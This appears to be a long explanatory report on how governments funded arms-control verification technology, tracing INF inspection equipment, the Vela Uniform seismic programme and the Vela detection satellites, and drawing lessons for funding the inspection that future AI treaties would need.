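# State-funded verification technology for arms control, and what it implies for funding AI inspection

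## What verification is and why private buyers do not pay for it

Arms control verification is how the parties to an agreement use evidence to judge whether each of them is keeping it. Monitoring means collecting that evidence, for example by photographing missile bases from orbit or recording ground tremors. UNIDIR's *Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, divides verification into three phases: parties monitor each other's activities, specialists analyse the data, and governments decide whether a party has complied. The decision is often political, because governments weigh more than the technical findings.

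For the first quarter century of nuclear arms control, the two superpowers monitored each other from a distance through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors, used without the other side's help. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the first agreements on strategic missiles in 1972 relied only on these means. Cooperative inspection entered the US-Soviet missile treaties with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In an inspection, the inspector checks a site or item that the host owns, and under a two-party treaty each state takes both roles in turn. Later treaties combined the methods. The parties exchanged lists of their weapons,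 checked samples of the lists through short-notice visits, and used satellites to look for unlisted weapons. The last such treaty between the United States and Russia expired in February 2026 with no successor.

### From a neutron count to a verdict

A problem under the INF Treaty illustrates the process. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a missile with three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, which carried one. Inspectors visiting former SS-20 bases needed a way to tell the two missiles apart. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study for the US Congress, describes the solution, a detector that maps neutrons. The plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons, and many of them pass through the missile's casing and canister. Inspectors count the neutrons at several positions, and three warheads produce a different spatial pattern from one.

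If the pattern fits a single warhead, the reading supports the host's declaration that the missile is an SS-25. A mismatch does not yet prove a violation, because the detector may be faulty or badly placed. The inspectors record the anomaly, analysts at home compare it with satellite images and the host's declared numbers, and diplomats raise it in the treaty's joint commission. A government decides whether to accuse the other side only after these steps. In the United States, the State Department leads on this judgment, according to *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), a review by the National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 at this political stage, after each side accused the other of violations and the commission could not settle the dispute.

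The Office of Technology Assessment sorts what such a check requires into levels. Neutron detection is a basic technology, and the mapper is a device. Together with people, procedures and data handling, the device forms part of a monitoring system. The system supports a monitoring measure, in this case the inspection of a missile base. The verification regime consists of all the measures, national technical means and the joint commission. Commercial demand falls at the higher levels. A reactor operator may well want a neutron detector, but has no use for a procedure for telling an SS-20 from an SS-25.

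### Why finished systems have no private customers

Demand for verification technology falls into two markets. The component market is for parts such as detectors, computers and chips, and it has many private buyers. The system market is for complete verification systems good enough for a treaty, and its buyers are governments or organizations that governments fund.

The most basic reason private buyers do not pay for verification is legal. Under principles the UN General Assembly endorsed in 1988 (reprinted by UNIDIR), verification is carried out by the parties to an agreement, or by an organization acting with their explicit consent. A company has no right to inspect a missile base, and it has no treaty of its own to verify.

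Governments need very few copies of a verification system. The INF Treaty provided for permanent monitoring at the gates of one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, so the United States needed only one working installation abroad. Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, began studying the concept in late 1983 and three years later received orders to build a full-scale demonstration within three months. A private developer would have had to recover the cost of that work from one sale, and further sales were doubtful. *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (Krass 1996) reports that permanent gate monitoring fell from favour in later agreements once its cost became apparent.

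The equipment must also work on territory that a possible cheat controls. Buyers of ordinary instruments want a correct reading, but a host under inspection may want a false one. Inspectors therefore need authentication, which gives them grounds for confidence that the readings are genuine. Hosts need certification, which assures them that the equipment is safe and leaks no secrets. The neutron mapper needed approval from the Soviet Union and from US export-control authorities, and talks on its specifications were still unfinished when the leaders signed the treaty. The parties took two more years to sign the memorandum that fixed the inspection procedures. These requirements add expense without making the instrument more useful to a hospital or a power station. If the inspected item is itself secret, as a warhead is, the equipment may also need an information barrier, which shows the inspector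 only the information both sides have agreed to share.

Secrecy shrinks the market further. Los Alamos National Laboratory tested warhead-monitoring instruments on a mock-up of a Soviet missile transporter, which staff could load with simulated warheads that matched real ones in shape, density and radiation. Few companies could build such a test site, and a company with access to one could hardly publish the results to attract other customers. Secrecy is also part of the value of national technical means, since much intelligence gathering works only while the target does not understand the method.

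Finally, nobody can sell the main benefit of verification because it is a public good, meaning that people can enjoy it whether or not they have paid. The CTBTO (2026), the Vienna organization that prepares verification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), sends every signatory information about a suspected nuclear explosion within hours. A ban that holds because cheats expect to be caught also protects people in countries that contributed little. An insurer or a bank might value that protection greatly and still have no reason to pay for it.

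This last argument explains why firms stayed away better than it explains why governments paid. Each superpower had enough at stake to pay alone, and had already bought much of the equipment for military intelligence. Krass notes that Cold War officials therefore treated satellites and listening posts as a "free good" for arms control. He roughly assumed that verification made up at most a tenth of the work of the main US satellite and signals agencies, which put its share of their costs at about $1 billion a year in the mid-1990s. The agencies never released their own figure. Any account of what verification cost during those decades therefore leaves out a large amount paid from intelligence budgets.

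Private firms were involved throughout, but as suppliers. According to Krass, contractors received most of the research money for national technical means, while the Energy Department's national laboratories did nearly all of that department's research on cooperative inspection, with some subcontracting. Industry's role was still small in 2021, when the National Academies found that the largest US funder, the research office for nonproliferation at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), dealt with industry only through small-business programmes, which received less than 4 percent of its research spending. Several officials and laboratory scientists explained that their mission was unlike anything industry faced.

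The reviewers were not fully persuaded, pointing out that diamond traders track stones from mine to shop much as nuclear inspectors track uranium, and that drug developers also have to draw conclusions from sparse data. But they accepted that large companies might see no profit in adapting their tools to arms control. Their evidence suggests that arms control can use commercial parts and algorithms, though a public customer still has to pay for adapting them.

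### What a single public buyer changes

In an ordinary market, many customers shape a product, but policy determines the specification for verification equipment. US planners decide which limits would serve the country, design a verification regime for those limits, and then ask the laboratories for equipment. This process often failed in practice. Decades of Soviet refusal had made on-site inspection look hopeless, so US agencies had sponsored little outside research on it before the INF talks. Policymakers later complained that the laboratories offered unusable or needlessly complex devices, while the researchers complained of short notice and badly specified problems.

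The government buys verification technology through several agencies with their own budgets, so calling it a "single buyer" is also a simplification. In fiscal year 1990 the Energy Department spent about $130 million on verification technology other than national technical means, and the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body, managed about $35 million more. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that there was "no one in charge" of the overall programme. Three decades later the National Academies also found that no organization was responsible for the whole. The policymakers, researchers and inspectors who had to agree on a device often worked in different departments.

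The public buyer also bears the risk that no treaty will take effect. The US Senate never ratified the SALT II missile agreement. START II, which the United States and Russia signed in 1993, never entered into force. The Trilateral Initiative, a US-Russian project with the International Atomic Energy Agency on inspecting weapons material, ended in 2002 after six years of work and was never put into use. After thirty years, the CTBT is still not in force because nine of the states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. A private investor facing this risk would demand a very high return or not invest.

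There is still a case for funding verification research early. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that a new monitoring technique can make it possible to negotiate limits that a government would otherwise dismiss as impossible to check. On this view, the research can be worth funding even if most of the techniques are never used. But governments have been reluctant to fund much of this early work. The same study found that the vast majority of US funds went to agreements already on the administration's agenda, partly because officials did not want to undercut their own negotiating positions.

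Between orders, suppliers depend on the budget cycle. Krass puts US research spending on cooperative verification at $83 million in fiscal 1986, $260 million at its peak in 1991 and about $220 million in 1994. Individual agencies' budgets swung more sharply. The Defense Nuclear Agency's verification budget tripled to $107 million in 1991, and its planners immediately proposed cutting it to $83 million. The National Academies warn that such swings drive away talent and raise the total cost. Commercial suppliers can leave the field when orders stop. The national laboratories have other government work to sustain them, but even they lose skills as people retire. In 2020 NNSA began paying directly to maintain those skills, through a stewardship programme that grew from $22.5 million to $60 million in its second year.

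### From laboratory to field

Engineers describe the progress of such equipment with technology readiness levels (TRLs), which run from 1 (a basic principle has been observed) to 9 (a proven system is in routine operation). The National Academies show how US responsibility for funding changes along the scale.

| TRL | State of the technology | Usual US funder |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Basic research to proof in the laboratory | NNSA's nonproliferation research office |
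| 5–6 | Prototype under increasingly realistic conditions | NNSA's arms control office |
| 7–9 | Demonstration, final testing and operation | The agency that will use the equipment |

Many projects fail between levels 4 and 7, which developers call the valley of death. Development costs more at this stage because prototypes must withstand heat, vibration and hostile scrutiny. NNSA's office for detecting nuclear explosions, which is unusual in developing its satellite sensors through to delivery, had $197 million in fiscal 2020, of which only $29 million went to levels 1 to 4.

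Most projects have no such sponsor. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor, examined 91 NNSA projects and found that 33 had passed to a user and 17 had entered service. Some of the others had no identified user and some were meant for future needs, so the low count reflects a lack of buyers as well as immature engineering. The gap between development and use has widened for arms control equipment because the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which used to help complete and field it, turned to other military work in the years before 2021.

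### Why the question now arises for AI

Proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence face the same problem. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) argued that states might agree on rules for developing AI and still be unable to adopt them, because none could check whether the others complied. They would need AI inspection, meaning technical methods for one party to check another's claims about how AI chips, models or data were used. Baker concluded that such checks could become about as manageable as nuclear ones, but only if someone first developed hardware inspection methods that protected secrets, resisted tampering and had an acceptable price. The nuclear record offers evidence on who should pay for that work.

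The nuclear cases can be compared on cost, time and institution. Costs are hard to compare because sources mix nominal dollars (money as spent at the time) with constant dollars (adjusted for inflation to one reference year), and because some costs fall outside the programme's budget. Krass found that hosting an inspection generally costs more than conducting one, since the host has to protect legitimate secrets from the visitors. Forecasts can also be misleading. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office expected INF monitoring to cost the United States between $641 million and $1.2 billion over thirteen years, but a study two years later put the figure at $490 million.

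Time here means the period from the first funded research to a capability that works in the field, which may come long before or after a treaty takes effect. A 1990 White House report to Congress estimated up to a year to engineer a system from existing technology, one to three years to adapt nearly complete research, and three to ten years for long-term research. The institution is the organization that kept the funding and staff together over the whole development period, whether a weapons laboratory, a military agency or an international secretariat.

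## Detecting underground tests: the Vela Uniform seismic programme

Vela Uniform was the research programme through which the United States learned to detect and identify underground nuclear explosions from the vibrations they send through the Earth. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) started it in 1959 and kept a leading role in the field until 1996. Its budgets survive for many of those years, and researchers can use later measurements to check whether the programme delivered what treaty negotiators had wanted.

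### The Geneva experts and the Berkner panel

In September 1957 the United States carried out RAINIER, the first nuclear test to keep all its radioactive debris underground. The explosion had a yield of 1.7 kilotons, equal to the energy of 1,700 tons of chemical explosive. With no debris in the air, distant observers could detect such a test only by its seismic waves. When Eastern and Western scientists met in Geneva in July 1958 to design a system for policing a test ban, RAINIER was the only underground nuclear explosion they could study.

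Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the delegations disagreed about how large the system had to be. The Soviet side proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The head of the British delegation suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land posts with about ten seismographs each, which he expected to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Unidentified events would need inspection, and estimates of their number ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 (American). The conference recommended a system similar to the British proposal.

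The agreement lasted only a few months. After further tests in Nevada in October 1958, US officials concluded that the proposed system would work reliably only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker, a method of evasion called cavity decoupling. Soviet scientists disputed the new data and doubted that the cavity method would work in practice. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, writing in *Physics Today* in 1998, found that US and Soviet scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling of data.

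President Eisenhower's science adviser asked a panel under Lloyd Berkner to look for improvements. Its March 1959 report recommended larger groups of seismometers at each post, modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing stations around the world, and a large programme of basic research. The panel proposed about $18 million a year for seismology, and another $12 million a year for two years for experimental explosions. Until then, US support for pure seismology had been about $0.7 million a year.

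The government accepted the advice and went well beyond it. It assigned the work to ARPA in September 1959, and in May 1960 the president announced a major expansion. According to *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961), spending rose from $10 million in the first fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million a year in the next. Bates called the programme the country's largest research effort in earth science at that time. It aimed to improve detection and identification markedly within two years.

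### How seismologists detect and locate an explosion

An underground explosion compresses the surrounding rock and sends out P waves, which travel through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. They are the fastest seismic waves, so they reach a distant station first. Detecting them means picking them out from constant ground noise.

An array, a group of seismometers wired to one centre, makes weak signals easier to detect. Analysts shift the recordings in time so that waves from a chosen direction line up, then add them together. The signal is similar in every recording, so it grows in the sum, while the noise differs from place to place and largely cancels out. Because the time shifts correspond to a direction, a single array can also give a rough location.

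Analysts then have to work out which signals at different stations belong to the same event. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to those of the RAINIER test. The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that stations had detected RAINIER only out to 400 kilometres. After protests, it raised the figure to 3,700 because of a recording in Alaska. Richards and Zavales note that the Alaskan record shows many signals of similar size that day, so it could hardly have revealed a secret test on its own.

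Once analysts have matched the signals, they compare arrival times at several stations to calculate where the waves started. To do this, they need to know how fast waves travel through the rock in between. In December 1961 the United States exploded a three-kiloton device called GNOME in a salt formation in New Mexico. The standard method placed the explosion so far from its true position that the real site would have fallen outside the 200 square kilometres that Soviet negotiators had offered to open for inspection. The method also put the depth at 130 kilometres, when it was about 350 metres. Inspectors applying the Soviet criteria would have classified GNOME as an earthquake. Seismologists could correct such errors by calibrating each region with events of known position, but they had no such events for most of the Soviet Union.

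### Telling explosions from earthquakes

The Geneva experts had relied on one test, called first motion, to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, so the ground at every station should first move up. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and at some stations the ground first moves down. Western experts noted that a host could swap a few wires to make an explosion's upward motion look like an earthquake's downward motion, which later inspectors would call an authentication problem. The test also failed because P waves often emerge so gradually from the noise that nobody can tell which way the trace moved first.

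The method that worked compares two kinds of seismic wave. Seismologists calculate the body-wave magnitude (mb) from P waves, which at long distances vibrate at about 0.5 to 5 cycles a second, and the surface-wave magnitude (Ms) from slower waves that travel along the Earth's surface, with each cycle taking around 20 seconds. An explosion is a brief push from a small volume, so it puts little energy into these surface waves. An earthquake generates them strongly because it moves rock along a much larger fault, over a longer time and with a shearing motion.

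Both magnitudes are logarithms of wave size, so a difference in magnitude corresponds to a ratio of wave sizes. In measurements from Nevada in 1971, the surface-wave magnitude (Ms) of earthquakes was on average 0.8 units higher than that of explosions with the same body-wave magnitude (mb), which means their surface waves were roughly six times as large (10^0.8 ≈ 6.3). The gap was wider for an explosion in the Aleutian Islands, which had an Ms of 3.9, compared with about 6.1 for an earthquake of the same mb.

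James Brune and colleagues at Columbia University published an early version of the finding in 1963, based on more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions, but too late for that year's treaty talks. The method is limited to shallow events and depends on measuring surface waves, which may be too weak at distant stations when the explosion is small.

### From magnitude to yield

To estimate the size of an explosion, seismologists use a formula that links magnitude to yield, fitted to tests whose yield they know. For explosions in wet tuff, a volcanic rock at the Nevada Test Site, a formula published in 1981 gives mb = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y, where mb is the magnitude and Y is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton test therefore has a magnitude of 3.92, and a ten-kiloton test has a magnitude of 4.73. Because magnitude is logarithmic, the larger test produces P waves about 6.5 times as large.

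The constants differ from place to place because the rock around the bomb determines how much of the energy becomes seismic waves, and some regions weaken passing waves more than others. For the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, a 1992 study found mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y.

| Formula | Magnitude at 1 kiloton | Magnitude at 10 kilotons | Yield at magnitude 4.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
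| US assumption around 1960: 3.9 + 0.67 log Y | 3.90 | 4.57 | about 19 kilotons |
| Nevada, wet tuff (1981) | 3.92 | 4.73 | about 10 kilotons |
| Semipalatinsk (1992) | 4.45 | 5.20 | about 2.5 kilotons |

In 1960 the United States proposed banning only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, which American officials believed corresponded to about 20 kilotons. At the Soviet test site it would have corresponded to 2.5 kilotons, making the limit much stricter than they realized, and stricter for the Soviet Union than for the United States.

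The same discrepancy can make a legal test look like a violation. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to a ten-kiloton explosion at Semipalatinsk would estimate about 38 kilotons. Yield estimates became politically important after the superpowers agreed to cap the size of underground tests in the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. Negotiators reworked the treaty's verification rules between 1982 and 1990. *The politics of verification* (Van Der Vink and Paine, 1993) concludes that the talks changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance and showed how people could misuse technical arguments for political ends.

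### The 1963 dispute over inspections

By early 1960 both superpowers had accepted the 4.75 threshold in principle, and the main quarrel was over how often foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events in the Soviet Union. US officials based their proposed number of visits on seismology. They wanted to inspect roughly 30 percent of the events the network could not identify, which they expected to mean about 20 visits a year. The Soviet government regarded the number as a political matter and saw inspections as an opening for espionage, and in 1961 it offered three visits a year.

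Research under Vela Uniform soon undercut the American figure. Earlier estimates of Soviet earthquakes had relied on records from 1932 and 1936. With newer data, seismologists lowered their estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 from 100 a year to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. The United States reduced its demand to between eight and ten inspections a year, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev stayed at two or three. The two sides also discussed placing sealed automatic seismic stations, nicknamed black boxes, on Soviet soil. US officials thought that as few as seven might be enough, but when the private talks ended on 31 January 1963, the Soviets would accept only three.

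Under the American rule of 1960, 10 to 15 unidentified events would have justified three to five inspections, close to the Soviet offer. But the United States had dropped the magnitude 4.75 threshold in 1962 and was now seeking a ban on all tests. Smaller events are more numerous and harder to identify, so some of the remaining gap between the American and Soviet positions had a technical basis.

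Richards and Zavales judge that the Senate would probably have rejected a comprehensive ban even with an agreed inspection quota. At congressional hearings in March 1963, Romney testified that the proposed network could detect most tests down to one kiloton in granite, but only down to 20 kilotons in loose alluvium, and that testing in a cavity could weaken signals by a factor of 200. Edward Teller, the most prominent scientific opponent of a ban, had told Republican members of Congress that accepting the Soviet terms would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of that summer left underground testing legal, and more than 1,500 underground tests followed over the next three decades.

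The programme kept its funding because nuclear testing continued. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for better monitoring of foreign explosions as a condition of supporting the treaty, so military intelligence needed the research whether or not diplomats returned to negotiating a full ban. Most of the improvement in seismic monitoring came from observing real weapons tests after 1963.

### What the money bought

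The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) puts total spending on seismology before 1970 at $202 million in nominal dollars. *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, a history of Norway's part in the work by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, gives about $450 million for Vela Uniform as a whole by the same date. The larger sum probably includes experimental explosions and research on inspection methods. Both totals imply that the programme did not stay at its 1961 rate of $66 million a year for long, since ten years at that rate would have cost $660 million.

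Of everything Vela Uniform paid for, the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) had the widest effect. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey built it on the Berkner panel's advice, and it grew to about 125 stations in more than 60 countries. In the 1950s only a few tens of institutions practised seismology, and they rarely shared their paper records. The new stations recorded continuously in one standard format, so researchers could compare recordings of the same event from around the world. Six of the stations recorded the first Soviet underground test in October 1961.

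The stations recorded mostly earthquakes, and earthquake science gained at least as much from the network as arms control did. The network's data supported the theory of plate tectonics, which transformed the earth sciences in the 1960s. Richards and Zavales credit the test ban effort with turning seismology into a modern quantitative science in little more than a decade. Seismologists probably could not have raised such sums for earthquake research alone, since the field had previously received only $0.7 million a year.

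ARPA's second large investment was in arrays of seismometers. The Large Aperture Seismic Array (LASA) in Montana began operating in 1965 with 525 seismometers. Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research centre that designed it, described the array as 200 kilometres across. In Barth's *Interview of Harry Sonnemann* (1998), the engineer who managed LASA's installation for ARPA traced the idea to Artemis, a secret Navy array of underwater microphones for tracking submarines. Robert Frosch, who had run the laboratory behind Artemis, moved to ARPA and argued that the same method would work in rock. Many seismologists doubted it, because seismic waves have far lower frequencies than underwater sound and meet different kinds of noise.

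The Air Force wanted to build 21 staffed stations that would record on magnetic tape, which Sonnemann thought would be expensive and would produce a truckload of tapes every day. He instead had each group of 25 instruments send digital signals over telephone lines to a centre in Billings, where an IBM computer combined them as they arrived. IBM had built the processor for Artemis and could draw on that experience. The Air Force also resisted paying for lightning protection, so Sonnemann had it fitted to one group as a trial. The first big storm destroyed all 500 unprotected amplifiers but none of the 25 protected ones.

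LASA cost about $10 million and could detect events down to about magnitude 4, including tests at Semipalatinsk. The office of the Secretary of Defense once asked how many such arrays would cover the world. ARPA answered that it would take 11, for $110 million. Sonnemann recalled that officials set the money aside for a few days, then changed their minds.

The next array was built in Norway, where the geology carries signals from Soviet test sites unusually well. Under a 1968 agreement, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment built 22 groups of instruments across an area 110 kilometres wide, which required agreements with 750 landowners. The United States paid 41 million Norwegian kroner for the construction, equivalent to about 400 million today, and supplied the seismometers and computers separately. NORSAR, the institute that took over the array in 1970, received about 96 percent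 of its funding from the United States in its first six years of operation. Its data were open to all, and Soviet experts were among the visiting scientists.

Scientists had noticed that the international network gave small events higher magnitudes than NORSAR did. Most blamed the network's practice of averaging readings from only the stations that had detected an event, but they had no satisfactory remedy. Frode Ringdal of NORSAR then developed a statistical correction, published in 1976, that largely solved the problem. It lowered the estimated number of events above magnitude 4.0 by about a factor of ten, which meant that a monitoring system would have fewer earthquakes to sort through and would raise fewer false alarms.

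### Whether monitoring had caught up by the late 1960s

Richards and Zavales argue that by the late 1960s seismic monitoring had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963. Their main evidence is an analysis of WWSSN data by Lynn Sykes and colleagues. Of the events of magnitude 4.5 and above, 90 percent had to be earthquakes because they were deeper than 30 kilometres or more than 25 kilometres offshore. Comparing surface waves with body waves identified all the others. By the later formulas, magnitude 4.5 corresponds to about five kilotons in Nevada tuff and just over one kiloton at Semipalatinsk. Romney had put the number of ambiguous earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China at 100 to 500 a year, but it turned out to be about zero.

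This is strong support if the standard is the 1960 threshold of magnitude 4.75. But by 1963 the United States was asking for a complete ban, and Richards and Zavales elsewhere treat magnitude 4 as the desired capability. The evidence at that level is weaker. LASA could detect events near magnitude 4, but detection alone does not show whether an event was an explosion or an earthquake. The 1971 study from Nevada found that the two could be distinguished below mb 4, provided stations could record the faint surface waves. Richards and Zavales also concede that the WWSSN would have needed more stations to monitor Eurasia properly.

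Evasion is the other weak point. The Berkner panel thought testing in a cavity could reduce the apparent yield about tenfold, much less than Latter had first claimed. Even a tenfold reduction would make a ten-kiloton test at Semipalatinsk look like a one-kiloton test, with a magnitude of 4.45, just below the range the Sykes analysis covered. Building such a cavity proved difficult. For one experiment, ARPA planned to have a cavity ready in a year for $3.2 million, but by 1965 the project had spent more than that without starting to excavate. A state trying to hide the work would have faced further obstacles. Still, in 1997 a National Research Council panel advised that the United States needed more research before it could confidently monitor evasive tests of a few kilotons.

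The claim therefore holds for unconcealed tests above the threshold first proposed, but is less secure for the total ban that negotiators were discussing in 1963. On that reading, a capability that ARPA had hoped to improve markedly in two years took close to a decade to mature. A government weighing a comprehensive ban in 1969 also could not have relied on some of this evidence, because the Nevada results stayed unreleased for several years and the Sykes analysis did not appear until 1983.

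Failing to build a network early also had a downside. The system recommended in Geneva in 1958 was never built, and American advisers had rejected it as inadequate. Comparing it with later networks, Richards and Zavales estimate that it would have worked down to magnitude 3, where signals are ten times weaker than at magnitude 4. By that estimate, it would have exceeded the advisers' own requirement.

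### Falling budgets and the end of ARPA's role

ARPA's seismic budget fell sharply once the large arrays were in place. The National Research Council's figures cover ARPA's spending on basic seismic research and array development, but exclude operating costs at the Air Force's monitoring centre.

| Year | $ million | Year | $ million | Year | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 31 | 1976 | 12 | 1982 | 18 |
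| 1971 | 20 | 1977 | 11 | 1983 | 18 |
| 1972 | 19 | 1978 | 9 | 1984 | 14 |
| 1973 | 12 | 1979 | 8 | 1985 | 14 |
| 1974 | 10 | 1980 | 11 | 1986 | 15 |
| 1975 | 9 | 1981 | 15 | 1987 | 16 |

The budget fell by almost three quarters between 1970 and 1979, and by 1987 it had recovered to about half its 1970 level. These figures are nominal, so the decline was steeper in real terms. ARPA gave universities around $6 million a year until 1983, so most of the reduction must have come from arrays and other systems.

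ARPA hurt the arrays by treating them as experiments with an end date. In December 1970, months after NORSAR opened, ARPA told the Norwegians that it would have met most of its research goals by mid-1972, and listed permanent closure among the options. It changed its mind in April 1972, when a comprehensive test ban again looked possible. Four years later ARPA shifted its priorities to single stations and proposed cutting the Norwegian array from 22 groups of short-period instruments to three. The Norwegians persuaded it to keep seven. In Montana, LASA was still running under a one-year contract of $525,479, according to Ford Aerospace's *Montana LASA Operation Technical Report for January 1978* (1978). Annual upkeep by then cost about a twentieth of the original construction price. Ford Aerospace's *Montana large aperture seismic array* records that the contractor stopped operations in June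 1978 and spent the rest of the year dismantling the array.

One benefit of the cut in Norway was that staff could experiment with instruments ARPA no longer needed for routine work. They worked with American colleagues to develop NORESS, a compact array for detecting high-frequency signals from up to 3,000 kilometres away. It opened in 1985 and became the model for small arrays in several other countries. This was possible because the institute and its specialists had survived the cut, with some Norwegian research money supplementing the American funds.

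Funding for university researchers became less secure in the 1990s. By then ARPA was spending most of its seismic money on computers and software for a prototype of the international data centre that now serves the CTBT. In 1990 Congress moved some of ARPA's funds to a new Air Force programme for university research, which made 57 awards between 1991 and 1996 and distributed $3.3 million a year from 1993. The programme's budget was in doubt every year, and the National Research Council reports that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. The National Academies' *U.S. Research Infrastructure*, a chapter of the same 1997 study, recommends a budget commitment of several years to keep the best researchers from leaving.

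In 1994 the Defense Department handed applied seismic research to the Energy Department. The understanding, according to Jih (2024) in *Seismology in Support of Negotiation, Implementation, and Verification of Nuclear Test Ban*, was that the Energy Department would build a programme at its national laboratories and continue to support universities and companies through open competitions. The Energy Department spent $4.4 million on outside research in fiscal 1996 and planned only about $0.4 million for 1997, while its own laboratories had $11.6 million for seismic work.

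ARPA's involvement ended in 1996, when the Defense Department merged its test ban research under a new office. That office had $29.1 million for fiscal 1997, of which $20.3 million went to developing the data centre and $8.8 million to outside research. Total US funding for outside research fell from about $12 million to just over $9 million in the year after the CTBT opened for signature, although researchers now had to cover radioactive particles and sound waves in the air and oceans as well as seismology.

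## Detecting tests from space: Vela satellites and their successors

Seismometers cannot detect a nuclear explosion in space, so ARPA's Vela programme also had a satellite branch, at first called Vela Hotel. After the nuclear powers paused testing in late 1958, some American officials worried that the Soviet Union might continue in secret. A panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky concluded that satellites could detect hidden tests in space. Sandia Lab News' *Happy 60th birthday to Vela, watchman for nuclear detonations* (2023) recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission and the Pentagon began separate studies in 1959 and merged them under ARPA later that year.

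### How a satellite recognizes a nuclear explosion

The X-rays, gamma rays and neutrons from a nuclear explosion in space can travel great distances because there is no air to absorb them. When the explosion is lower down, its radiation interacts with the atmosphere and produces light and radio waves, so a satellite needs different sensors for the two environments. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Cosmic custodians* (2022) explains that computers on the ground check whether the signals appear in the right proportions, then estimate where and when the explosion happened and how large it was.

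The first Vela satellites carried sensors only for explosions in space. *Some Contributions of the Vela Satellite Program in Space Research* (Axtell and Potter, 1965) describes how they worked. Each X-ray sensor contained cesium iodide, which glows briefly when radiation hits it, and a tube that turned the glow into an electrical pulse. The neutron counters sat in eight pounds of plastic, which slowed the neutrons enough for the counters to register them. The spacecraft had 20 sides, with X-ray sensors at the corners, so at least four sensors faced any source within range. The electronics counted a signal as a detection only if several sensors responded at once. Electrons and protons in space could also set off the sensors, so other instruments measured these particles and analysts subtracted their effect.

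A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a double flash of light. The fireball shines intensely for about a millisecond. Its shock wave then overtakes the fireball's surface and forms an opaque shell of hot, electrically charged gas that hides the brighter fireball inside. As the shell expands, it cools and becomes transparent, and the fireball shines through again for anywhere from a fraction of a second to several seconds. Scientists know of no single natural event that produces this pattern. Larger explosions take longer to reach the second peak, so the timing also gives an estimate of the yield.

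A bhangmeter, the instrument that records the double flash, is a light sensor that measures only brightness, at intervals shorter than a millisecond, and takes no picture. The bhangmeters on the later Vela satellites could locate an explosion only to within about 3,000 miles, which would often leave several countries under suspicion.

### From feasibility test to working system

Two government laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, designed the radiation detectors and built the electronics that processed their signals, respectively. In November 1961, the Air Force awarded the contract to build the spacecraft to a private company, Space Technology Laboratories, which later became part of the aerospace company TRW.

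Early on, ARPA planned nine launches, at a cost of $104 million, just to find out whether detection from orbit was feasible. It planned so many launches because rockets and satellites of the time often failed. By mid-1961 the plan had changed to ten satellites, launched in pairs, for $67 million. The estimate rose to about $80 million before the first launch.

ARPA launched the first pair of Vela satellites on 16 October 1963, six days after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect. They orbited on roughly opposite sides of the Earth, more than 100,000 kilometres above it, and worked so well that they settled the feasibility question at once. ARPA then spread the remaining launches over several years and improved the sensors each time. The Air Force at first opposed the slower schedule, and later proposed a separate operational system, which the Pentagon's research chief rejected. By the time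 ARPA handed the programme to the Air Force at the start of the 1970s, it had launched twelve satellites for about $155 million in nominal dollars, or roughly $13 million each.

That is about a third of the $450 million cited for Vela Uniform in the Norwegian history, and the satellites went from first studies to a working system in only four years. Detection was physically easier from space than by seismology, because the satellites had a clear view and far fewer natural events could be mistaken for a bomb.

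Governments nevertheless accepted the treaty before any Vela satellite had flown. Robert Sproull, who became ARPA's director in 1963, later argued that there would have been no treaty without the agency's work, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff trusted its forecasts of what the technology would do. Sproull was judging his own agency, but the dates show that the chiefs had only forecasts to rely on. Satellite monitoring of the atmosphere took longer than monitoring of space. Satellites with light sensors pointed at the Earth did not fly until April 1967, so for three and a half years the United States had to monitor atmospheric tests by other means, such as sampling the air for radioactive debris.

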